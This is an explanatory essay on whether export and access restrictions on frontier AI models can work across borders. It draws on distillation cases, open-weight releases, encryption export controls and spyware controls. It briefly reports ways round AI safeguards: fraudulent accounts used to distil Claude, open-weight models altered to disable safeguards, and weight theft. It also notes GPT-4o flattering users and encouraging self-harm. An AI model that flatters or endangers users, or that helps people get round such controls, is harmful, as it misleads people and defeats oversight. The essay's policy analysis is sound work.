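# Can national restrictions on frontier AI models work when software crosses borders?

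## What is restricted, and why borders are said to defeat it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers of these models, and the governments they answer to, sometimes limit who may use them. Anthropic, an American developer, does not offer its Claude models commercially in China, citing national security in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as the British defence think tank RUSI recounts in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. US export law calls the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil a "deemed export". Such measures are product-level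 restrictions, which use export licences, regional blocks or bans to limit who may obtain or use a named model or service.

Critics say these restrictions cannot work because software crosses borders too easily. Most would rather see governments regulate AI capabilities or uses. Capability-level regulation imposes duties based on what a model can do, whoever sells it, or on a proxy such as the computing power used to train it. The EU's AI Act partly takes this approach, presuming that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has high-impact capabilities (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). Use-level regulation targets harmful acts done with AI and the services and materials those acts need.

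### How a model reaches its users

A developer trains a model by running very large computations on specialised chips. This produces the model's weights, or parameters, a long list of numbers that encode what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so control over it depends largely on where the weights go after training.

The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's servers, and customers use the model over the internet through an app or an API, which is an interface that lets one program send requests to another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, posts the weights for anyone to download.

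Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare what OpenAI can do when problems appear in a hosted model and in an open-weight one. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. It could stop distributing the file, but existing copies would still work and people would keep sharing them. A host can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse, close accounts, and filter requests and answers. Someone who downloads a model can switch off such filters or retrain the model, and Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have modified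 specifically to disable safeguards.

Governments and companies can intervene at four points along this route: the chips, the weights, hosted access, and the model's final use.

Chips come closest to being a chokepoint, a step that few parties control and that users cannot easily avoid. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives four reasons: advanced training needs many chips, large numbers of them are detectable, they are easy to count, and few companies make them. Even so, some chips evade the controls. Gomes reports that the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

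Weights have almost none of these properties. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which had more parameters than any earlier open-weight model when it came out in April 2026, is an 865-gigabyte download (Willison, *DeepSeek V4*, 2026). It fits on a portable hard drive, though running it takes far more expensive equipment. A government can forbid a developer under its jurisdiction to publish weights, or require it to guard them against theft. After publication, the remaining place to act is the distribution platform, which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes as the natural point for access controls. But a platform can remove a file only from its own site.

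Hosted access gives the most detailed control. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, the legal analyst Kristian Stout (2026) points out that an API's owner can see new accounts, payments and query patterns long before any regulator could. Cloud companies, which rent out the computers that run many models, are in a similar position. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government require these companies to verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks must verify their customers to prevent money laundering. It also reports another researcher, Alexander, objecting that people can run capable open-weight models in so many places that a few large cloud providers are no longer a bottleneck.

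Laws that apply at the point of use can punish fraud or computer intrusion regardless of which model the offender ran. But punishment comes only after the offence, and only for people the authorities can identify and reach.

### The sceptical argument

A few days after the June order, Yair Grindlinger put the case against it compactly in Ynetnews' *Why regulation isn't the solution*. Regulating at the product level, he said, is "a non-viable strategy in a borderless market". His argument, with the additions that other critics make, runs as follows:

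1. Determined actors, meaning attackers willing to spend money, time and legal risk to get round a restriction, can obtain comparable capability abroad or keep their access at home.
2. Restrictions do bind law-abiding people, including the defenders who use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.
3. The net effect on safety is therefore nil or negative.
4. Regulation should therefore aim at dangerous capabilities or harmful uses.

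Grindlinger is chief executive of Surf AI, a security vendor, and has a commercial interest in his conclusion, since his remedy is to equip companies with the most advanced AI on the market. But plenty of people without that particular interest agree with him. More than 40 security specialists had signed an open letter against the order by the Sunday after it, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Fable 5's skill at demonstrating that a software flaw is exploitable seemed to have alarmed the White House, but the signatories said that users could get the same capability from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, other Anthropic models and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7.

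The argument depends heavily on the word "comparable" in its first premise. Grindlinger went further and called the free Chinese models "equivalent", but DeepSeek does not claim this. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts V4-Pro's reasoning roughly 3 to 6 months behind the best closed models and rates it slightly below them on agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. The reasoning comparison was with GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, not with Fable 5, which came out in June. Ynetnews also wrongly places V4-Pro's release on the weekend of the order, seven weeks after the actual date. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, did release a model that weekend. It gave subscribers GLM-5.2 on 13 June and let everyone else download the weights on 16 June, as Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. The order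 went out on 12 June, so the free download came four days later, not on "the exact same day" as Grindlinger said.

The first two premises are also in tension. If other models are as good as Fable 5, defenders can switch to them and the order does them little harm. If Fable 5 is much better, attackers who cannot get it also lose something. Critics answer that the two groups do not have the same choices. Edgard Capdevielle, the head of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". A hospital's security team cannot open an account under a false name, and the hospital may well forbid Chinese software; a criminal gang has neither problem. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the third step depend on who attacks, how hard they try and what they end up using. The first premise concerns only determined actors, and many would-be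 attackers may not be determined.

The critics disagree on the fourth step. Grindlinger wants the authorities to track down "the bad actors themselves", which is use-level regulation. Stout would have the companies that host models police their own customers, since they can prevent misuse most cheaply. Gomes would build safeguards into the chips. The failure of product-level restrictions does not by itself justify any of these alternatives, because borders hinder them too. A hacker abroad may be as hard for an American prosecutor to reach as a Chinese model is for an American licensing office.

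### Three ways across a border

"Software crosses borders" covers several different events, and a restriction that stops one of them may do nothing about another.

In the simplest case, an excluded user switches to a substitute, another model that can do the same task, made by a company outside the restricting country's jurisdiction. This requires no leak of the restricted model. V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 both carry the permissive MIT licence, so using them does not break a contract. How good the substitute is depends on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Rules about the domestic product cannot prevent this substitution, but controls on chips might limit it if they slow the foreign developer down.

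The second route is remote access, where people use a model they are not allowed to use without obtaining a copy of it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a group of outsiders had been using Claude Mythos Preview continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic had reserved the model for vetted organisations. Anthropic also says that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, despite its block on China.

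A third possibility is that somebody makes a copy. A thief who takes the weights gets the whole model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to prevent this by the security firm Irregular and the research organisation RAND, counts 38 distinct ways to attack, available to a range of attackers from opportunistic criminals to states. Know-how can also leak, and it is harder to protect than a file. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of it on. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which it can collect without a break-in. This is a normal technique when a company applies it to its own products. According to Anthropic, the three laboratories wanted the 16 million exchanges for distillation.

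A distilled copy is usually weaker than the original. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign companies of industrial-scale distillation in April 2026. He said they could make similar models and sell them for less, but could not reproduce the full capabilities of the American originals.

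The routes reinforce one another, which makes restrictions harder to enforce. Illicit remote access supplies the answers for distillation, and distillation improves the foreign substitute. According to Stout, Kratsios alleged in July that Moonshot had built its open-weight model Kimi K3 by distilling Fable. If Kratsios is right, a lapse in one company's customer checks, which a host can normally correct by closing accounts, led to a model whose weights nobody can recall.

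### Four standards of effectiveness

Whether a restriction works depends on its goal. Sceptics mostly expect it to deny access, which is very hard with software. But a government might be satisfied with a restriction that delays malicious users, costs them money and exposes them. For example, it might limit a hosted model to vetted customers. A gang of extortionists might still get in, but only after spending four months and a good deal of money, and the host might then notice their unusual traffic and identify them.

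The table applies the four standards to a real and less clear-cut case, Anthropic's block on China. It relies on the company's account of the three laboratories. Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it competes with them and supports export controls.

| Standard | A restriction meets it if | Anthropic's block on China |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | the excluded actor never gets comparable capability | Not met: the laboratories obtained millions of answers |
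| Delay | the actor gets it later than it otherwise would | Doubtful: MiniMax turned to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release |
| Higher cost | the actor must spend more money or effort, run more legal risk, or accept a worse tool | Met: the laboratories depended on fraudulent accounts, which Anthropic could close |
| Better visibility | the host or the authorities can see misuse and tell who is behind it | Met: Anthropic traced each campaign to a laboratory, and found MiniMax's before the resulting model came out |

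The result on delay would be different for a Chinese company that obeys the block. It must wait until a model it is allowed to use catches up, so its delay is about as long as the capability lag. The visibility also came more from hosting than from the block, since Anthropic could have studied the same traffic from openly registered customers.

Some critics accept much of this. Security Boulevard's *Trying to Control AI is Like Holding Sand* accepts that export controls may slow the spread of a technology and raise its cost, but asks whether the delay brings any lasting advantage. In cybersecurity it can, because flaws repaired during the delay stay repaired. In August 2026, more than 100 technology and financial companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter on the premise that defenders have "a limited window" before AI-enabled attacks become far more common (OpenAI, *A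 call for collective action on cyber defense*). On that view, a delay of a few months is worth having, provided that defenders have good tools in the meantime. The June order did badly on that condition. According to RUSI, Anthropic could not easily separate foreign customers from American ones, so it suspended the two models for everybody.

Restrictions can also make it harder to see how models are used. Gomes warns that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may "reduce visibility without proportionally reducing risk". The same restriction can lead some users to sneak back into a hosted service, where they leave records the host can examine, and others to download foreign weights, which leaves the host no records of their use.

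## Theory: when an imperfect barrier still reduces harm

Lawyers had a similar argument about the internet in the 1990s. Sceptics reasoned much as Grindlinger does now, and the main theoretical defence of imperfect restrictions comes from the reply to them.

### The dispute over borders online

Johnson and Post (1996) pointed out in *Law And Borders* that distance makes almost no difference to an electronic message, and that neither party needs to know where the other is. They thought government efforts to control the flow of data across physical borders were "likely to prove futile", at least in countries that wanted to take part in world trade. Officials could not inspect so much traffic, and US Customs had largely given up on anything that arrived by modem. Electronic barriers would also fail, because a "determined seeker" of forbidden material could get around them.

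Johnson and Post thought that a government that wanted to keep particular material from its citizens had two bad options. It could outlaw the internet and cut itself off from trade, or it could try to impose its rules on everyone whose material reached its territory. If it chose the second, it could not complain when other governments did the same. If Minnesota may regulate a foreign gambling site because Minnesotans can open it, Singapore or Iraq may regulate American companies on the same ground. Johnson and Post wanted governments to leave most of the rules to the people who run and use online services, and to insist only on vital local interests.

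Jack Goldsmith, in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998), accepted that a government can rarely punish a publisher abroad. It can enforce its laws against people who are in its territory or have assets there, and against a few others with the help of foreign courts. But foreign material reaches local readers through local internet providers, hardware and software, and a government can regulate these and the readers themselves. Doing so makes the material harder and more expensive to obtain. Some people will still obtain it, just as some fifteen-year-olds get into bars with fake IDs despite checks at the door, but "regulation need not be perfect to be effective". Goldsmith's test is whether the added difficulty and expense reduce the activity to a level the government can accept.

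Both sides could cite the case of CompuServe, an online service with staff and servers in Germany. In December 1995 the Bavarian justice ministry threatened to prosecute it over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe had no way to block the groups in Germany alone, so it blocked them for customers worldwide. Sceptics cited this as a warning that one country's rules could restrict users everywhere. Goldsmith focused on the company's next steps. It gave its German users filtering software and began looking for a way to block the groups only in Germany. He expected such tools to become cheaper and more precise. Anthropic still had no such tool ready for the June 2026 order.

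People sometimes overstate Goldsmith's claim. He argued that states can regulate the internet and have the right to, but not that they should, and he admitted that his tools would not solve the problem of suppliers who move to a safe haven. This limitation matters more for AI than it did for pornography. Bavaria wanted to protect people in Germany, so it made sense to press German intermediaries. A government that restricts a frontier model is usually worried about what people abroad will do with it. It has firm control over the developer at home, but an attacker in one foreign country can run a model from a second on computers in a third, without needing an intermediary in the restricting country until the attack begins.

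The two papers disagree less about hosted models than their titles suggest. Johnson and Post observed that passwords, fees and membership rules make boundaries *within* the internet very easy to build, and that keeping intruders out of an online system might be easier than sealing a physical border. A hosted model sits behind this kind of boundary. Johnson and Post's pessimism fits open weights much better, because they have no such protection.

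### Chokepoints and the incentive to leave

Goldsmith's approach requires an intermediary that people cannot easily do without. In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) argue that such intermediaries emerge because newcomers to a global network gain most by joining where everyone else already is, so the network tends to grow around a few hubs. SWIFT, which banks use to send one another payment instructions, had about 500 users in 22 countries in 1977. By 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

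A state with legal authority over a hub can cut an adversary off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or collect information from its traffic, which they call the panopticon effect. The state needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub to act, not just a hub on its territory. The United States and its European allies had these in finance, so together they could monitor SWIFT and exclude banks from it. On the internet, American law let the government demand data from technology companies but gave it no comparable power to make them shut other countries out, so it spied extensively but excluded hardly anyone.

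After the June order, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* described the United States as controlling a "critical chokepoint" that it could open or close as it liked. This is clearly true of Fable 5, but much less certain for the capabilities that worried the government. Farrell and Newman exclude markets with many suppliers from their theory, giving the example of oil, which a buyer can get elsewhere. Frontier AI lies somewhere between SWIFT and oil. It has few developers at the very top, but their users are much less tied to them than banks are to SWIFT, because a programmer can change models alone, while a bank that leaves SWIFT needs other banks to leave with it.

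The panopticon effect may last longer than the chokepoint effect, because a host can keep learning from the users who remain until they leave too. Anthropic learned a good deal from the three Chinese laboratories' traffic.

Farrell and Newman expect users to leave eventually if a state presses too hard. States stay in a network while the benefits of membership outweigh the drawbacks, and coercion adds to the drawbacks. When the United States moved to cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers, the Chinese government began to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, apply the theory to the June order: "Coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." They compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it afterwards. Europe,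 though an ally, built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

So a restriction can work today and make the next one weaker. This effect is easy to overlook because it falls on a later government. How quickly it appears depends on how other countries replace the restricted models. Building a frontier developer is slow and very expensive, and Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of states could do it. Switching to another country's open-weight model is quick, but it may only replace one dependency with another, because, as they note, China could restrict its companies' future models too. A country would keep the weights it had already downloaded but lose the updates, and old models quickly lose their value.

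### Displacement

An individual user can leave in an afternoon, while a government may take years. Gomes's warning about lost visibility depends on where that user goes. If users have no supervised alternative, he expects people to use AI tools without their organisation's approval, countries with little computing power to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand to move to providers outside Western regulation. In each case, activity that somebody could partly audit moves to places where nobody audits it.

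Gomes's claim that restrictions displace attackers differs from the claim that they are futile, and in one respect it is stronger. A futile restriction leaves attackers as dangerous as before, but displacement may make them more dangerous, because a host that might have noticed them no longer can. Displaced attackers may also have to use a worse model, though. Gomes's argument therefore depends on the lost visibility mattering more than the lost capability, and he does not measure either.

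His evidence that people get round prohibitions is better than his evidence that this increases harm. He cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders from spring 2025, in which 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using public AI tools they had prohibited. Suspicion is weak evidence, and most of these employees were presumably trying to finish their work. The survey also doesn't show how many would have used the tools without a ban. Even if the ban stopped half of them, the same 69% of organisations could still report that someone was breaking it.

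Gomes leaves open that some restrictions can work. He thinks monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more users where auditing is possible, though people set on evading oversight would still leave. He prefers openly distributing weights and building safeguards into the chips that run them. He compares these safeguards to door locks, which are useful even though they don't prevent every burglary, and says the right test is whether a measure makes evasion meaningfully costlier and more complex. This is also Goldsmith's test, and it would be odd to hold access restrictions to a stricter one. If both have to pass the same test, the case for chips over licences depends on how much each hinders evasion and how each affects everyone else.

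### Buying time

Even a restriction that nobody evades works only for a limited time if other developers keep improving. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that limiting the spread of advanced AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it impedes good uses along with bad ones. They urged governments to also work on adapting society to AI. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner used this argument to explain what restrictions are for.

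Toner, an AI policy researcher, notes that training the best model of the day gets more expensive, while matching any particular level of performance gets much cheaper once somebody has reached it. A policy aimed at the frontier can therefore concentrate on a few very large computing clusters. But a terrorist only needs a model good enough to help a novice attack a power grid or engineer smallpox, and the price of reaching that fixed level keeps falling. By her estimate, a task that requires a world-class cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

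Nuclear weapons were easier to control than AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* attributes the partial success of nuclear controls to enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Toner asks what would have happened if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have had to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would have become more invasive and less effective every year, and she expects the same of any attempt to permanently prevent the spread of a fixed AI capability.

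She still thinks governments should act. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people can foresee a dangerous capability and when anyone can obtain it. During this time, defenders know roughly what is coming and can prepare. Governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting capabilities earlier or by delaying their spread with limited restrictions. She suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, using the best models to build defensive software before attackers have anything comparable, and planning for recovery from large attacks. For defense against biological weapons, she lists screening of DNA orders, broad-spectrum vaccines and stocks of protective equipment. Several of these measures don't involve AI, and they keep working after the restriction has lapsed.

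The value of a delay here depends on how people use it. If defenders do nothing with an extra six months, the same attacks come six months later.

The buffer may also be very short. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, puts the lag between proprietary and open models at six months and thinks it could give defenders time to act in favourable conditions. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* quotes a similar figure from the security-testing company XBOW, which judged that the open-weight GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos had it come out half a year earlier. A large software company can repair a great deal in six months, but a water utility with old equipment and two technicians probably cannot. CEPS adds that it is difficult to decide who counts as a defender, and a list of vetted organisations is likely to include the software company long before the utility.

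Toner acknowledges that the necessary changes may be too hard to make in time, and that a new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, and is less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

### A worked example

One small calculation can combine the quantities that Goldsmith, Gomes and Toner describe. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates.

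Suppose that 100 attackers each make one attempt. The success rate is 20% with a frontier model, 15% with a substitute, and 10% without AI. While the frontier model is available to everyone, all the attackers use it and 20 succeed. The government then restricts it. Eighty casual attackers stop using AI but still attack, and 8 succeed. The other 20 are determined and switch to the substitute, and 3 succeed. Successful attacks fall from 20 to 11.

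Defenders have lost the model too, so attacks may now succeed more often. Suppose this multiplies every attacker's success rate by the same factor. The restriction still reduces harm if 11 times that factor is less than 20. The break-even factor is therefore 20 ÷ 11, or about 1.82, which is an 82% increase in the success rate.

If the mix is reversed, so that only 20 attackers are casual and 80 switch to the substitute, which succeeds 19% of the time, then 2 casual attackers and 15.2 determined ones succeed. The total falls only from 20 to 17.2, and the break-even factor is 1.16. If lost defences made attacks succeed 50% more often, the restriction would still help in the first case (16.5 successes) but cause considerable harm in the second (25.8).

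In general, let *c* be the casual share of attackers, and let *m*, *s* and *n* be the success rates with the restricted model, with the substitute and with no AI. Then

break-even factor = *m* ÷ [*c* × *n* + (1 − *c*) × *s*]

The table adds two variations, with 20 successes before the restriction in every row.

| Illustrative case | Successes under the restriction | Break-even factor |
|---|---|---|
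| 80 casual; 20 switch to a 15% substitute | 8 + 3 = 11 | 1.82 |
| 20 casual; 80 switch to a 19% substitute | 2 + 15.2 = 17.2 | 1.16 |
| 80 casual; 20 switch to an equally good substitute | 8 + 4 = 12 | 1.67 |
| All 100 switch to a 15% substitute | 15 | 1.33 |

In the third row, determined attackers lose nothing, which is the sceptics' first premise. Successful attacks still fall by two-fifths, because most attackers were not determined. To conclude that restrictions achieve nothing, sceptics also need to assume either that there are few casual attackers or that defenders lose a lot.

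The fourth row partly supports the sceptics. Whether an attacker counts as casual or determined depends on how much trouble it is to use a substitute. If a foreign service offers a good model free in a browser, even casual attackers will use it. As the substitute gets better and easier to use, Toner's buffer runs out and successes rise back towards 20, unless defenders have meanwhile lowered all the success rates. The actual gap between restricted models and their substitutes may be much wider than in these examples, since Woodward and Rogoyski report that the open-weight Kimi K3 completed a simulated network intrusion once in ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models.

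Displacement can move attackers from a monitored model to an unmonitored one. Suppose the model's host monitors its customers and stops a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, so that 15 succeed before the restriction instead of 20, while nobody monitors the substitute. With 80 casual attackers, the restriction cuts successes from 15 to 11, and the break-even factor drops to 1.36. With 80 determined attackers and the 19% substitute, successes rise from 15 to 17.2, even if defenders lose nothing. Gomes's worry is justified in that case, which requires effective monitoring by the host, a good substitute and a large share of attackers who switch.

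So far every successful attack has counted the same, but a state's hackers or a professional extortion gang may do far more damage than a casual attacker. Suppose each success by a determined attacker causes ten times as much damage as one by a casual attacker, and set the host's monitoring aside again. In the first case, the 20 determined attackers account for 40 of the 56 units of damage before the restriction. After it, casual attackers cause 8 units and determined ones 30, for a total of 38. The break-even factor is therefore 1.47, down from 1.82 with equal damage per success. In the case with 80 determined attackers, the restriction reduces damage from 164 units to 154, and the break-even factor is only 1.06.

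As determined attackers cause more of the damage, deterring casual ones matters less, and the break-even factor approaches *m* ÷ *s*, the success rate with the restricted model divided by the rate with the substitute. That ratio is 1.33 if the substitute succeeds 15% of the time and 1.05 if it succeeds 19% of the time. A government that mainly fears a few capable enemies should care much more about the quality of the substitute than about how many amateurs the restriction deters. If those enemies keep using the restricted model through an intermediary, the ratio is 1, and any harm to defenders makes the restriction a net loss.

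## Historical comparison: encryption, spyware and other controlled technology

Governments have restricted software before, and those cases give some idea of how good the substitutes were, who switched to them and what defenders lost. The closest precedent is American control of encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it.

### Encryption as a munition

After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption were military, and the United States classed every encryption product as a munition (Diffie and Landau 2005, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*). Exporters needed a separate licence for each sale, which named the product and the customer. Approval could take weeks or months, and manufacturers who sold through resellers often did not know the final customer. The law also required officials to refuse militarily imprudent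 exports, even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere.

These rules became a serious problem for banks and other businesses once they began to send data between computers. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Commerce Department agreed with the software company RSA Data Security to quickly approve exports that used certain algorithms with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in a month or so. The government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES) had 56-bit keys, which took about 65,000 times as much work to search.

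By then Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, had written Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email program with much longer keys than the export rules allowed. Zimmermann said he would share it only with Americans, but it soon spread around the world, according to Jarvis and Martin in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. Meanwhile MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did nothing. But when Phil Karn asked to export a diskette of source code from the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, the State Department classed it as a defence article, although more than 1,500 copies of the book had already sold overseas.

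The US government eased its controls on encryption exports in stages. From 1993 it promoted Clipper, an encryption chip for which federal agencies would hold spare keys, but few people wanted one. In 1996 the Commerce Department took over most encryption exports from the State Department. It relaxed the rules for 56-bit products in 1998, after a machine costing a quarter of a million dollars had cracked a 56-bit key. On 14 January 2000, it published rules under which key length hardly mattered and companies could export mass-market products after a single review. Officials could still review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern", according to the Commerce Department's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

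Evasion was only one reason for the retreat, because the controls had also become too costly for the United States. Diffie and Landau point to the demands of internet commerce, to open-source programs that had no single manufacturer to license, and to the government's wish to buy strong commercial products. Congress was close to passing a similar reform, and two courts had ruled that Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, had a free-speech right to publish encryption code, although the second ruling never became final. Jarvis and Martin, who interviewed people involved in the Clipper policy, conclude that the policy failed mainly because industry argued that it would hold back American technology companies abroad.

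### Counting the substitutes

During the dispute, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues tested whether foreigners needed American encryption. Their paper, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), updated a survey begun in 1993, using requests on specialist mailing lists, trade magazines, buyers' guides and web searches. They found 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than DES. One of the two teams had obtained many of the products over the years and judged their average quality comparable to that of American ones.

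The survey is good evidence that the controls did not deny strong encryption to anyone determined to have it. It is much weaker evidence of how many people used strong encryption, because it counted products, not users. Only about a fifth of those products were known to be strong. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work. In an appendix, a group of Commerce Department advisers warns that counting foreign products is "not an accurate measure of the impact of controls".

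The advisers were more worried that foreign companies could use stronger encryption to win whole markets. Brokat, a German company, barely existed in 1994. It offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in the Netscape and Microsoft browsers, and within four years it had half of the European internet-banking market. Encryption itself brought in at most a tenth of its revenue.

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. They asked readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter for examples, then searched Wikipedia, app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub. They found 865 products from 55 countries. Of these, 546 were foreign, and 44% of those were free. They knew the list was incomplete, and they judged quality from marketing material, which is a poor guide to whether encryption works.

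This survey concerned a different policy. By 2016 the United States was debating whether to make companies build in "backdoors" that would let the police read messages. Schneier and colleagues concluded that smart criminals would switch to foreign products. They accepted that a backdoor would catch criminals too lazy to switch, but thought such people would probably make other mistakes and get caught anyway.

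The 1999 survey cannot prove that export controls on encryption products "did nothing to reduce their availability around the world", as Schneier and colleagues claim, because nobody knows how many products foreign companies would have made without the controls. The later survey counted fewer foreign products, 546 compared with 805 in 1999, even though most of the controls had gone. Schneier and colleagues think the world needed fewer products because the internet had made it easier to buy from anywhere.

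### Weak by default

Diffie and Landau criticise the controls, yet they write that the policy "succeeded for forty" of its fifty years. Even in the 1990s it had more effect than the product counts suggest. A typical American computer company made over half its sales abroad. Producing a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else was expensive, the two had to work together, and foreign customers could see that they were getting the inferior product. Many companies therefore made only the weak version, so the export rules also held back encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted its use. Campaigners for looser rules agreed that the controls were effective. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* called them "the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption".

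Encryption faced obstacles besides the controls. It was difficult to build into existing systems and brought little benefit until nearly everyone used it.

Weak defaults suited the NSA because its equipment had to select which messages to record within a fraction of a second. When few people used encryption, an encrypted message stood out as interesting. If everyone had used it, even badly, the volume would have overwhelmed the agency's collection systems. The NSA therefore gained a good deal as long as ordinary users did not encrypt their messages, even if some of its most important targets used PGP.

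A government trying to prevent AI-enabled attacks is in a different position, because it gains nothing when harmless users go without a model, and a few determined attackers may do most of the damage. The harm to defenders is a closer parallel, since encryption export rules left ordinary people and businesses with weaker protection.

The comparison also depends on how a developer releases its model.

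| | 1990s encryption program | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier take it back? | No | No | Yes, by cutting off access |
| What does a user need? | An ordinary computer | Anything from a laptop to very expensive servers | An account and an internet connection |
| Who can build an equivalent? | A skilled programmer using published mathematics | A developer with a great deal of computing power | A developer with a great deal of computing power |
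| Is a stronger version much more useful? | Not once the encryption is practically unbreakable | Often | Often |

Open-weight models resemble encryption more than hosted ones do, but both kinds of model differ from encryption in the last two rows. The knowledge needed for encryption was public and international. People and companies outside the United States submitted 10 of the 15 candidates to replace DES as the American government standard. A foreign product that used a sound algorithm correctly was a full substitute for an American one. Foreign AI models may be less capable, which matters until they are good enough for the attack in question.

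### Spyware and intrusion software

Spyware gets into a phone or computer undetected and lets someone else monitor it, or sometimes take control. It resembles the hacking abilities that worry governments about frontier models more closely than encryption does. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common export-control lists, added spyware in 2013, but each member decides on its own licences. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, describes the rules as covering systems that generate, deliver or control "intrusion software", essentially software that evades a device's defences to extract or change data.

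Companies and security researchers objected that this description also fit their own work. Penetration testers attack a client's systems to find weak points, and researchers who discover a flaw need to tell the people who can repair it, who are often in another country. In 2017 the members added notes that exempted reporting flaws and responding to cyber incidents. The notes do not explicitly exempt penetration-testing tools, and some governments seem to control the more advanced ones. Better drafting could not have solved this problem completely, because attackers can use some of the same tools. AI models that find and exploit flaws raise the same problem.

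Spyware companies have often moved or restructured. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, listed "strategic jurisdiction hopping" among six trends in its study of 49 of them, which covered 1992 to 2023. One company, originally called Candiru, changed its name four times in nine years, as Dark Reading notes in *Commercial Spyware Use Roars Back Despite Sanctions*. Some companies move because they want more forgiving laws, but others open an office in the EU to help them sell there, so not every move is an escape from export controls.

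Resellers also help buyers get around national restrictions. In *Mythical Beasts*, Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold (2026) report that Bangladesh, which bans direct trade with Israel, obtained Israeli surveillance technology in 2018 through companies in Hungary and Thailand. They doubt that the purchase could have happened without intermediaries. They also found that brokers and resellers raise prices, and suggest that governments could require these businesses to disclose more about their deals.

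Bromley and Maletta nevertheless think export controls have produced "significant results". Licence applications leave a record of who sells what to whom, and governments can refuse a sale, attach conditions to it or prosecute a company that does not apply. The industry is also small enough to watch. Bromley and Maletta identified 43 spyware makers in 18 states, 25 of them in India, Israel or Italy. They do not estimate how much more spyware would have been sold without controls, so the case that controls make the trade more visible is stronger than the case that they reduce sales.

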